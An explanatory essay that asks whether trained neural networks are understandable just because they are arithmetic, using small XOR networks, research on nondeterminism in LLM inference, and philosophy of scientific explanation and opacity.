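# Whether neural networks can be understood in principle: the "just science and math" argument and its limits

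## The argument and the kind of network it is about

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions, many times over. Such networks recognise faces in photographs, play Go, and produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. What a network does depends largely on a long list of numbers inside it, called *weights*. An automatic procedure called *training* finds the weights by repeatedly correcting them using examples, so nobody chooses them one by one.

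Since all of this is arithmetic, many people conclude that anyone could in principle explain whatever a network does, and that talk of mystery is either confusion or marketing. Others agree about the arithmetic but reply that it leaves them with little idea why a network gives a particular answer. The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about what "explain" and "understand" mean, and it is easier to follow with an example of an actual network.

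### A network small enough to work by hand

Neural networks are built from *units*, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). Perhaps the most common function is max(0, z), where z is the sum, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the biases as well as the weights, so "weights" will refer to both from here on. Engineers arrange units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. One run of this arithmetic from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

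Take two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and ask for a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Two units between input and output, known as hidden units, are enough:

- h1 = max(0, x + y)
- h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
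| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows that the network works. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, which is the right answer except when both are on, where it gives 2 instead of 0. The unit h2 is zero in every other case, so subtracting it twice corrects the error without changing the other outputs.

Someone who understands this can answer questions that the table does not cover. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the network output 1 whenever at least one input is on. The unit h2 alone is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. To detect "exactly one of three", the network needs the third input added to both sums, a new unit h3 = max(0, x + y + z − 2), and the output h1 − 2·h2 + h3.

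The hidden units are necessary here because no single unit could do the task, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w1·x + w2·y + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To output 0 on (0, 0), it needs b ≤ 0. To output 1 on (1, 0) and on (0, 1), it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding those two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, hence w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. So the unit also outputs 1 on (1, 1), which is wrong. A group of units can compute things that none of its members can, so knowing exactly how one unit works is not enough to know what a group of them will compute.

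This network can be stored in a file as nine numbers: 1, 1, 0 for the first hidden unit, 1, 1, −1 for the second, and 1, −2, 0 for the output. Someone given only these numbers and the rule for combining them could fill in the whole table correctly without ever noticing what h2 was for.

### Where the weights come from

People chose the nine numbers above knowing which function they wanted the network to compute. According to the textbook chapter *Breaking Through*, anyone in 1969 who knew the target function could design a network for it by hand, but no broadly effective method existed for training networks of several layers. Hand design doesn't work when nobody can write down the target function. For example, no one has a formula that takes the brightness of a million pixels and yields "dog", but people do have many photographs labeled "dog".

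*Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019) describes the standard approach to training. The weights together form one long list, θ, and each choice of θ gives a different function from inputs to outputs. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the function does on the examples, such as the fraction of labels it gets wrong. Training searches for a θ that makes the loss small, usually by gradient descent. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the procedure moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until the engineers stop it.

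The small network can illustrate one such step. Suppose eight of its numbers are right and stay fixed, but the ninth is −1 instead of −2. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1, and the right answer is 0. Let the loss be the square of the error. The rate of change of the loss with respect to the faulty weight is 2 × (1 − 0) × h2 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, and the output falls to 0.8. Every further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten steps the weight is about −1.89. The other three examples don't affect the weight, because h2 is zero for all of them. The weight approaches −2 even though nobody entered that value or wrote a rule about double counting into the procedure. In real training, all the weights change at once, from random starting values.

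Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained by the same procedure on a far larger scale. They learn from text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Whitney (2026), in *Doc 08 NN Review*, illustrates this with a network that scores possible next words after "It was a dark and stormy", with "night" at 0.894, "evening" at 0.045, "day" at 0.039 and "morning" at 0.009. Software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Further training on examples of helpful and polite replies turns this general text predictor into a chatbot.

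People write one program, and training it produces another. The first contains the layout of the network, the loss and the search procedure. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training the same network consists of millions of weights. Students learn to read those lines in a course, but the weights do the recognising, and no person wrote them. In ordinary software, by contrast, a person writes the code for a feature, such as letting a customer tip the driver in a delivery app.

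### The argument in five steps

Stated in full, the case for thinking that a trained network holds no real mystery runs like this:

1. The weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic fix the network's output. (This is the *determination premise*.)
2. Anyone who holds the weights can read all of these things and recompute the output.
3. People can explain whatever follows from known facts by known mathematics.
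4. So people can, in principle, explain the network's behaviour.
5. So people already understand the network, or will with ordinary effort.

All five steps hold for the nine-number network, which is probably a good part of the argument's appeal. Most people who make the argument have worked through a similar example, on paper or in a course, and came to understand the network as they did the arithmetic.

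The first two steps concern a machine and what anyone can calculate about it. (Chatbots often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and the determination premise has to allow for that.) The third step moves from calculating a result to explaining it, which may not follow, since people can calculate a result without being able to explain it. By the fifth step, the subject is what people understand, and the words "in principle" have dropped out. With millions of weights, a computer can still carry out the forward pass, and anyone can print every intermediate number. But the printout won't include an explanation like "h2 cancels the double count", so somebody has to find one, if one exists.

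One can therefore accept part of the argument and reject the rest, as most people in this dispute do, including some whom readers regard as its defenders.

### What each side has claimed

In January 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, replied that year in a column for the blog of CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Hill called deep learning "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box" rather than a black box. People find a dog classifier puzzling because its units do not match the features they would list, such as a wet nose, ears and fur. Hill asks why anyone would expect them to match. People may recognise dogs by the gait or the tilt of the head instead of the features they name.

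This firmly defends the first two steps but not the fifth, because Hill never promises that anyone will come to see why the classifier answers "dog". She concludes that wanting an account in familiar concepts is itself the mistake. She may be right about many networks, but the only way to find out whether a particular network has parts that match human concepts is to examine it.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) make a bolder version of the argument in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, claiming that experts do understand these systems. They argue that people know how the networks are put together "because we designed and built them", and also know what the networks are for and which function they are trained to approximate. In their view, unpredictable behaviour does not count against this, since experts understand pendulums and databases, which also behave in ways that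 nobody can predict. They suspect that the word "understanding" is now used to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

The point about pendulums is a good one, and it disposes of some loose talk. The list of things known has a gap in it, though, and a second small network makes the gap visible. Keep the same layout of two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the same task, but use these weights:

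- h1 = max(0, x − y)
- h2 = max(0, y − x)
- output = h1 + h2

On the four inputs in the table, this network gives the same answers as the first, but it does so by measuring how far apart the inputs are rather than by counting. Both networks have the same layout, purpose and target function, which is everything on Guest and colleagues' list. Given the input (½, ½), as if both pixels were half lit, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Someone who knows only the design and the goal therefore cannot tell which of the two networks is on the computer, or what it will do with an input that was not among the examples.

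The two do differ in their weights, and the purest form of the argument starts from there. Wegner (2025), in *The 'Black Box'*, an essay written as a conversation with ChatGPT, holds that once the weights are in place "functions are exactly and precisely whatever they are mathematically defined to be". On this view, nothing about a function is hidden, and asking what it means is a confusion. Wegner illustrates this by asking what 2πx² means. ChatGPT agrees with almost all of this, but its agreement adds no support to the argument. One of its replies does contain the standard objection that computing an output exactly is different from understanding conceptually what the function does. Wegner answers that functions have no internal structure or meaning beyond their definition.

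That is true of functions in the mathematical sense, and the two small networks are the same function on the four inputs. But they use different procedures, and anyone who asks how a network works wants to know the procedure. Wegner's more interesting argument is that a huge number of other weight settings would have fitted the training examples equally well, so the setting that training found is arbitrary and there is nothing to learn from studying it. The two networks are a counterexample to this too. Which one training produces may be an accident of the starting values, but they give different outputs at (½, ½). The more ways there are to fit the examples, the more a user gains from knowing which one they got.

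The other side does not dispute the arithmetic. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote in 2023 that they knew the mathematics of a trained network exactly, down to the simple sum that each neuron performs, but did not know why those sums produce the observed behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording grant that researchers can have a complete description of a network, including every weight and operation, but write that "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". They think people understand the network's layout, loss and learning rule far better than how the trained network works.

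Gyges makes the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* and is unusually willing to accept deflationary descriptions, writing that a language model is glorified autocomplete and just a bundle of statistics about words. Rivers are likewise just water, but someone who knows that still knows almost nothing about any given river. When a model writes a poem, each word depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the millions or billions of numbers in the network. No one can hold all of that in mind, or work out what the poem will be by reading the training code.

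The best-known statement of this side is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He contrasts the delivery app with a model that summarises a financial document, where nobody can say precisely why the model chose certain words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built", and calls the resulting ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Guest and colleagues' suspicion about motives has some basis here, since Amodei's company sells these models, but it does not explain the whole complaint, which is older than the market for chatbots. A 2016 article in Nautilus had already acknowledged that people can know everything about what neural networks are doing, because they are only computer programs, but observed that people could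 discern very little.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Much of the disagreement persists because "black box" can mean either a device that nobody can see inside or one whose insides people can see but cannot make sense of.

*The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) describes a university event at which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience who fully understands how modern AI systems work. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes and that no one does. Henry, an amateur researcher who had come to give a talk arguing that AI is *not* a black box, found that he agreed that no one fully understands these systems. He realised that the slide had conflated whether we can see inside a model with whether we understand it. A customer who uses a model through a company's online interface can't see inside it, because that access is limited to sending text in and getting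 text back. Someone who holds the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer.

In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at the university's Kempner Institute, gives what such a person faces a better name, a glass box. The weights, numbers and geometry are all in plain view, he says: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Fel's glass box is the same object as Hill's white box, but Fel has made a career of looking for the kind of further meaning that Hill thinks it doesn't have.

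The second step of the argument is that anyone with the weights can read them and recompute the output. This shows that the network is not a "black box" in the sense of being inaccessible, at least to those who have the weights. It does not show whether they can understand what they read. A regulator who obtained a commercial model's weights would be in the same position as the company's own engineers, with billions of numbers and an exact rule for combining them, and would still need to interpret them.

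## Whether the weights fix what a network does

Anyone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will probably get two different answers, even though the weights are the same both times. This looks like a counterexample to the determination premise. Either the premise is false or something besides the weights and the question affects the answer.

### The random choice of words

One source of variation is deliberate. The software that chooses each next token usually picks at random, in proportion to the network's scores. In the "dark and stormy" example, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "night" if the number is below 0.894, "evening" if it is between 0.894 and 0.939, and "day" if it is between 0.939 and 0.978. The same forward pass can therefore give "night" on a draw of 0.5 and "day" on a draw of 0.95.

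A short program computes these draws from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always yields the same draws. Engineers can also eliminate the draws through the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. At zero, it always picks the top-scoring token, so the weights and the input should be enough to fix the answer.

### A thousand runs with the randomness off

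The weights alone do not fix what a network does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed this with an experiment. Researchers gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have split many more times later.

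Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so the computer must round anything in between to one or the other.

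- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078, so the result is 1.0078.
- The 1 earlier: 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so the result is 1.

A large language model adds up thousands of products at a time, and they can be added in many different orders. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most networks, do many of these additions in parallel, but the routines in a typical forward pass set the order in advance. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical bits every time. The lab found that a popular explanation for why the order changes between runs, that GPUs combine parallel additions in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong.

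The order does depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests from different users that the server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the routine may split a long sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. Other users' requests can therefore change the rounding in a user's answer, although none of their text leaks into it. The server is deterministic if every request on it counts as part of the input, but each user sees only their own request.

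The forward pass itself does not always repeat exactly. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on one type of Nvidia machine, a rerun matched the original exactly at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced the mismatches to a single routine, and after they switched it off, every position matched.

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't visibly change the output, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After that, each run was continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers a server produced one request at a time with its answers to the same requests under load. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference,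 then drifted apart almost immediately.

Changing the hardware or batch size can substantially change a model's results, even when the weights stay the same. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most likely next token. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Doing the same calculations in a 32-bit format eliminated the variation on that test.

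### Getting the same answer every time

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add the numbers in each sum in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new routines increased the time a server needed for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

Later work has reduced the slowdown from making answers repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the throughput of SGLang, a popular server program, fell by more than half, because it slowed down all eleven. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, report producing repeatable answers with 4 to 17% more time per token than usual. They also found that in ordinary use, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics questions.

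The repairs are not yet complete. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used server program. They varied the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier results. Most configurations passed every test with one model, but with another model every configuration failed at least some comparisons in every category. They then built their own server, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They also gave a machine-checked proof that it always will, assuming among other things that the compiler works correctly.

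Changing the hardware can also change the results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that different types of GPU use different routines for the same multiplication, and that some of their circuits round differently. They got bit-identical results for most of a model's arithmetic on three generations of GPU by fixing the order of addition and avoiding those circuits. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same dependence on the batch in image generators, even with a fixed seed, and reports no tested fix.

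### The amended premise

Getting the same output again therefore takes more than the same weights and the same question.

| What has to stay the same | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The weights | The company updates the model |
| The full input | Hidden instructions, earlier messages or the date differ |
| The seed, if the software picks tokens at random | Each request gets a new one |
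| The order of the arithmetic | The batch size changes with the load |
| The hardware and software | The request goes to a different type of GPU |
| Replies from the outside world, if the system uses tools | A web page changes between two searches |

It is easy to overlook part of a network's input. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for one model inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to different inputs. The differences between those answers looked like a hardware fault. Tools make this problem larger, because whatever a search returns becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Someone who wants to repeat the run later needs a log of what the tools returned.

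Xin and colleagues write the dependence as y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B). The output y depends on the prompt x, the seed s, the model's code and weights M, the deployment D (including the hardware and server software), some fixed settings T, and the state of the batch B. Their repair makes y independent of B.

This works only if the other requests affect nothing except rounding. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". *DiFR* (2025) points out that limits on how much each expert can handle may make a token's route depend on the other tokens in the batch. Where this happens, the other requests are inputs even in exact arithmetic, and anyone repeating the run would have to supply them too.

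Each counterexample to the determination premise added an entry to the table. If the list were open-ended, the premise would be empty, because any process is fixed by everything that affects it. But the list is short, and engineers can control or record every item on it. When they did so for the Feynman prompt, 80 answers became one. The amended premise is true, and variation in a chatbot's answers is not evidence of anything in the network beyond arithmetic. However, the weights and the question alone do not fix what a user will read.

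The second step of the argument, that anyone with the weights can recompute the output, needs the same amendment. Most people also can't do this for leading models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies don't publish the weights. That commercial decision doesn't affect whether people can understand networks in principle.

### Why this output, and why these weights

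Someone who has everything in the table can rerun the network and print every intermediate number. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this printout the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. Even if such a proof counts as an explanation, it doesn't explain why training produced these weights, which is a separate question that the phrase "fixed by the weights" conflates with why this input gave this output.

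The nine-number network outputs 0 on (1, 1) because h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the last weight is −2. In the version where training corrected that weight, it is −2 because any other value gave an error on the example (1, 1), and training gradually removed that error. The first explanation uses only the weights and the input, while the second uses the example, the loss and the step size. The file of nine numbers contains none of those three, and it would be the same if a person had typed in the −2.

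The Feynman answers show the same gap in a large model. They diverge at "Queens" because two continuations had nearly equal scores, and rounding determined which one the model produced. A complete record of the forward pass would show which multiplications led to those scores, but not why the weights give the two phrases nearly equal scores. The training text may have contained both about equally often, but checking this would require examining the text and the training run.

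*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) makes a similar division using Aristotle's four causes. It treats a trained network's layout as the material cause, the algorithm the network runs as the formal cause, the process that produced it as the efficient cause, and its task as the final cause. A forward pass is evidence about the formal cause. The efficient cause lies in the past, and different histories can lead to networks that do equally well on the same task.

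Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how much small differences in a network's training history matter. They copied a network early in training, changed the copy very slightly, in some cases by altering a single weight, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed. The two reliably ended up as different networks. Both performed about equally well, but blending their weights gave a network with a higher loss than either, a sign that training had settled on separate solutions. The same small change had no such effect when made later in training.

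So even understanding the training recipe thoroughly does not answer the second question, because both of Kwok's networks came from the same recipe. This makes it less reassuring when Lillicrap and Kording argue that the recipe is the part people understand and the more useful thing to know. They have a point about usefulness, because an engineer who wants a network for a new task gains more from the layout, loss and learning rule than from a finished set of weights. But a user who wants to know why a particular network has a certain fault needs that network's history.

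Engineers can preserve that history. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed the order of addition in training as well, so that it could repeat a run exactly when looking for the cause of a fault. The determination premise therefore extends to the weights, given the training code, the data and their order, the starting values and the arithmetic. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) describes a method that records every change to every weight and uses the record to divide a unit's activity into contributions from individual training examples. The method did not cover transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and it works only if someone sets up the recording before training begins.

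## The difference between deriving, predicting and explaining

The third step of the argument wrongly assumes that people can explain any result that follows from known facts and known mathematics. If they could, the amended determination premise would settle the dispute. But a result can follow from known facts without anyone being able to say why it holds, as an example from school arithmetic shows.

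### Four notions and one multiplication

A *derivation* works out a result step by step from the full low-level description, whether or not anyone learns why the result holds. For example, a computer can follow the rules for multiplying digits to find that the square of 111 is 12,321, the square of 1,111 is 1,234,321, and the square of a number made of nine ones is 12,345,678,987,654,321. These answers are right, but the steps don't show why the digits in the last one climb to 9 and come down again.

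An *explanation* gives the reason a result holds and what would change it, usually leaving out most of the detail. Multiplying 111 by itself on paper means adding 111, 1,110 and 11,100. The columns of that sum contain one, two, three, two and one ones, so the answer is 12,321. If the number being multiplied by itself has ten ones, the middle column adds up to 10, which needs a carry, so the pattern breaks and the answer is 1,234,567,900,987,654,321.

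A *prediction* states a result in advance, by whatever means. Someone who sees that the squares of 11, 111 and 1,111 are 121, 12,321 and 1,234,321 can correctly guess that the square of 11,111 is 123,454,321, without multiplying anything or knowing why the pattern holds. The pattern fails when the number being squared has ten ones. It is also possible to explain an event without being able to predict it. Geologists explain an earthquake by the slipping of a fault under strain that built up over centuries, but they can't name the day of the next one.

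*Understanding* is a person's grasp of an explanation, which they show by answering new questions without running the whole calculation. A student who can recite the sentence about columns but has no idea what happens with ten ones has an explanation without understanding it. Another student may understand it well enough to see that the pattern must fail there, without ever having derived the result by multiplying ten ones by ten ones.

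Accurate prediction is valuable by itself. The neural network AlphaFold 2 has predicted three-dimensional shapes for over 200 million proteins, and when researchers checked its predictions against data, a large share proved very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this record justifies believing the next prediction. AlphaFold's forward pass is also a derivation, but it derives the network's output from the network's weights, not the protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. The result gives a biologist a prediction about the protein but doesn't explain the protein or the network.

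Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. It would revolutionise science and technology, but they expect scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its answers.

The third step is therefore false as stated. A defender can make the weaker claim that an explanation exists and somebody could find it, which is true of the multiplication. But finding that explanation required noticing the columns, which nobody does just by multiplying more carefully.

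### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic example in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. Putnam asks why a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one.

Putnam grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could treat the peg and the board as lattices of atoms, calculate every path the peg could take, and deduce from the laws of physics that no path leads through the round hole and at least one leads through the square hole. He says this deduction would not explain why the peg fits only the square hole, or would be a terrible explanation if it counted as one. The good explanation is that the peg and the board are both rigid, and that the peg is smaller than the square hole but too big for the round one, since its face measures about 1.33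 inches from corner to corner.

The geometrical account is more useful for answering new questions. A physicist who has done the calculation for a wooden peg has to start again for a steel one, because its atoms are different, whereas the geometrical account covers both. It also shows that a square peg fits the round hole once its sides are shorter than about 0.71 inches. Because rigidity is part of the account, we can also tell when it no longer applies. For example, someone could squeeze a peg of soft clay through the hole.

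### Dennett's two boxes

Higher-level explanations can be harder to find than the one for the peg. In a thought experiment from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes scientists who have every physical detail and still can't find the higher-level explanation.

A wire connects two black boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever anyone presses the first button, the red light flashes, and whenever anyone presses the second, the green light flashes. The amber light never comes on. Scientists try this billions of times without exception, and then they open the boxes.

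Pressing a button makes computer A send a long string of ones and zeros down a wire to computer B, which processes the string and switches on a light. The scientists understand every step. But the strings vary, and the scientists can't find anything that all the strings that turn on the red light have in common, except that they turn it on. When the scientists make up their own strings, they get the amber light.

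Eventually they meet the two people who built the boxes. Each builder had independently compiled a large collection of facts about the world. The first button makes computer A send a true statement, and the second makes it send a false one. Computer B translates the statement into its own format and checks it against its own collection. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the string made no sense.

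The strings that produce red are all true, but nobody could see this by looking at the voltages. Anyone who knows it can also say how to break the pattern. If somebody enters a mistake in box A's collection of facts, the first button will sometimes produce green.

Much like Dennett's scientists, someone who has a network's weights can derive the result of any single run but doesn't know why the runs agree. But the scientists could ask the builders, who had put the regularity into the boxes and could explain it. Someone studying a trained network has no such builders to ask, because nobody put its regularities there.

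### Whether the higher-level account is only a summary

Reductionists in this debate think the lowest-level account already contains everything there is to know. They can reply that "shape", "rigid" and "true" are shorthand, which people use because they can't calculate everything from the atoms. In their view, the atoms determine the peg's shape and rigidity, so geometry adds nothing to the physics. A being with unlimited time and memory could work out what every possible peg would do, whether wood, steel or clay, and would lose nothing by never using the concept of a square.

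Much of this is right. The peg doesn't obey laws of geometry in addition to the laws of physics, and the truth of a sentence doesn't make current flow through a wire. Sometimes the low-level detail is also what someone needs. For example, rounding determined which of the Feynman answers said "New York City", and no account of what the model had learned about Feynman could identify those answers.

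The claim that the being would lose nothing is the weak part. Its results would amount to an enormous table with one row for each peg. The rule that a square peg fits a round hole when its diagonal is shorter than the hole's diameter is a fact about the whole table, and no single row contains it. The being can't say what the pegs that got stuck have in common unless it notices this rule, and noticing it means using the idea of a diagonal, as everyone else does.

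Dennett's boxes make the reply even harder to defend. Complete physical knowledge of the boxes does not include why their two collections of facts agree. They agree because both describe the same world. The reductionist can extend the calculation to the builders and everything they wrote about, but this would derive billions of red flashes one at a time without explaining why there were no exceptions.

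So reductionists can keep their view of what the world contains. But the third step is about what people can explain, and people can't do the long calculation.

Philosophers of science have mostly stopped looking for a single level at which everything should be explained. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to *mechanistic interpretability*, the research that tries to explain networks from their internal parts and the connections between them. The paper describes mechanisms as nested. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, or explain it by the channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and the choice between them depends on what the biologist wants to know.

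If the level depends on the researcher's purpose, two researchers can divide the same network into different parts without either being wrong, a drawback Williams and colleagues accept. This already happens with one popular method, which splits a network's activity into *features*, properties of the input that the network represents. The researcher's settings affect whether the method finds a few broad features or many narrow ones. Many in the field see this as a fault and hope to find the one true division. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one, and would judge a division by how well it helps people predict the network and intervene in it.

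### Marr's three levels in the small network

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known way of sorting such accounts in his book *Vision* (1982). He separated three levels: what a system computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and how it physically carries out that procedure. The two small networks for "exclusive or" compute the same function but use different procedures, since one counts the inputs and the other measures the difference between them.

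| Marr's level | The counting network | The difference network |
|---|---|---|
| Computation: what is the task, and why? | Output 1 when exactly one input is on | The same |
| Algorithm: what are the steps? | Count the inputs, then subtract twice the amount by which the count exceeds one | Take the difference in each direction, keep the positive one |
| Implementation: what carries out the steps? | Nine numbers, on a chip or on paper | Nine other numbers, on a chip or on paper |

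The algorithm can also stay the same while the numbers change. If we double the weights into h1 in the counting network and halve the weight out of it, the file becomes 2, 2, 0 for the first hidden unit, 1, 1, −1 for the second, and 0.5, −2, 0 for the output. Three of the nine numbers have changed, but the output is the same for every input because h1 is twice as large and counts for half as much. Any other positive factor would also work, so there are infinitely many such files. The sentence "h2 cancels the double count" is true of all of them, while someone who derives the outputs from one file learns nothing about the others.

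*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings in large networks, where the procedure stayed fairly constant across training stages and model sizes, although different parts of the network carried it out.

Marr's levels also help clarify the dispute over whether experts understand neural networks. In Guest and colleagues' list of what experts know, a network's purpose and target function belong to the computational level. Its layout and weights, which anyone with the file can read, are close to the implementation level. Researchers who complain that they can't say how a network tells a cat from a dog lack an account of the level in between.

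Filling in that level is hard because a plausible account can be wrong. Hu and colleagues warn against two mistakes, and the counting network can illustrate both.

One mistake is to assume that a network uses every piece of information that a researcher can find in it. The network makes its correction with h2, but on the four input pairs in the original table, h1 equals 2 exactly when both inputs are on. A researcher could therefore read "both on" from h1 and wrongly conclude that h1 is the part that detects it.

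The other mistake is to think that deleting a part reveals what it does. Deleting h2 changes the output on (1, 1) from 0 to 2, and deleting h1 changes it to −2. Both parts matter, but these results alone don't show which one does the counting and which one does the correcting. Neuroscientists met the same problem in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disturbed downstream circuits, which made the region's contribution look larger than it was.

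Anyone can check each step of a derivation. Explaining the result also requires identifying which steps matter, and this needs separate evidence.

### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers call a process *opaque* to a person who does not or cannot know the steps that matter. The term comes from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. According to the blog Crooked Timber (2026), he realised about thirty years ago that neural networks raise some of the same questions as Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random draws. Both methods can be sources of knowledge even when they are opaque.

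*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes the standard definition of opacity, which Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that bear on what the person can know. He called a process *essentially* opaque to someone if they could not know all of those elements, given the kind of being they are. A simulation with more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime is essentially opaque to humans.

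Whether a network is essentially opaque depends mostly on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, then a large language model is essentially opaque to people, but so are a weather simulation and a big spreadsheet. Guest and colleagues rightly refuse to call this sort of ignorance a mystery. If the relevant elements are facts such as "h2 cancels the double count", then even the nine-number file is opaque to someone who has just received it, but not essentially, because that person can work out what h2 is for. The two sides should be arguing about whether the same is true of a large network.

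An earlier definition, from Humphreys in 2004, has the same gap. It describes transparency as the ability to "decompose the process between model inputs and outputs into modular steps", as quoted by Greif in a conference abstract. A forward pass consists entirely of steps, but they may not be modular in the useful sense, which requires that a person can say what each one is for. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that people use "opaque" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the person facing it.

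In 2020, the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. An engineer who has fixed the batch, the seed and the order of addition, and has kept a log, has a very high degree of run transparency. The engineer can also read the program that multiplies the matrices, but still lacks functional transparency, which more logs won't provide.

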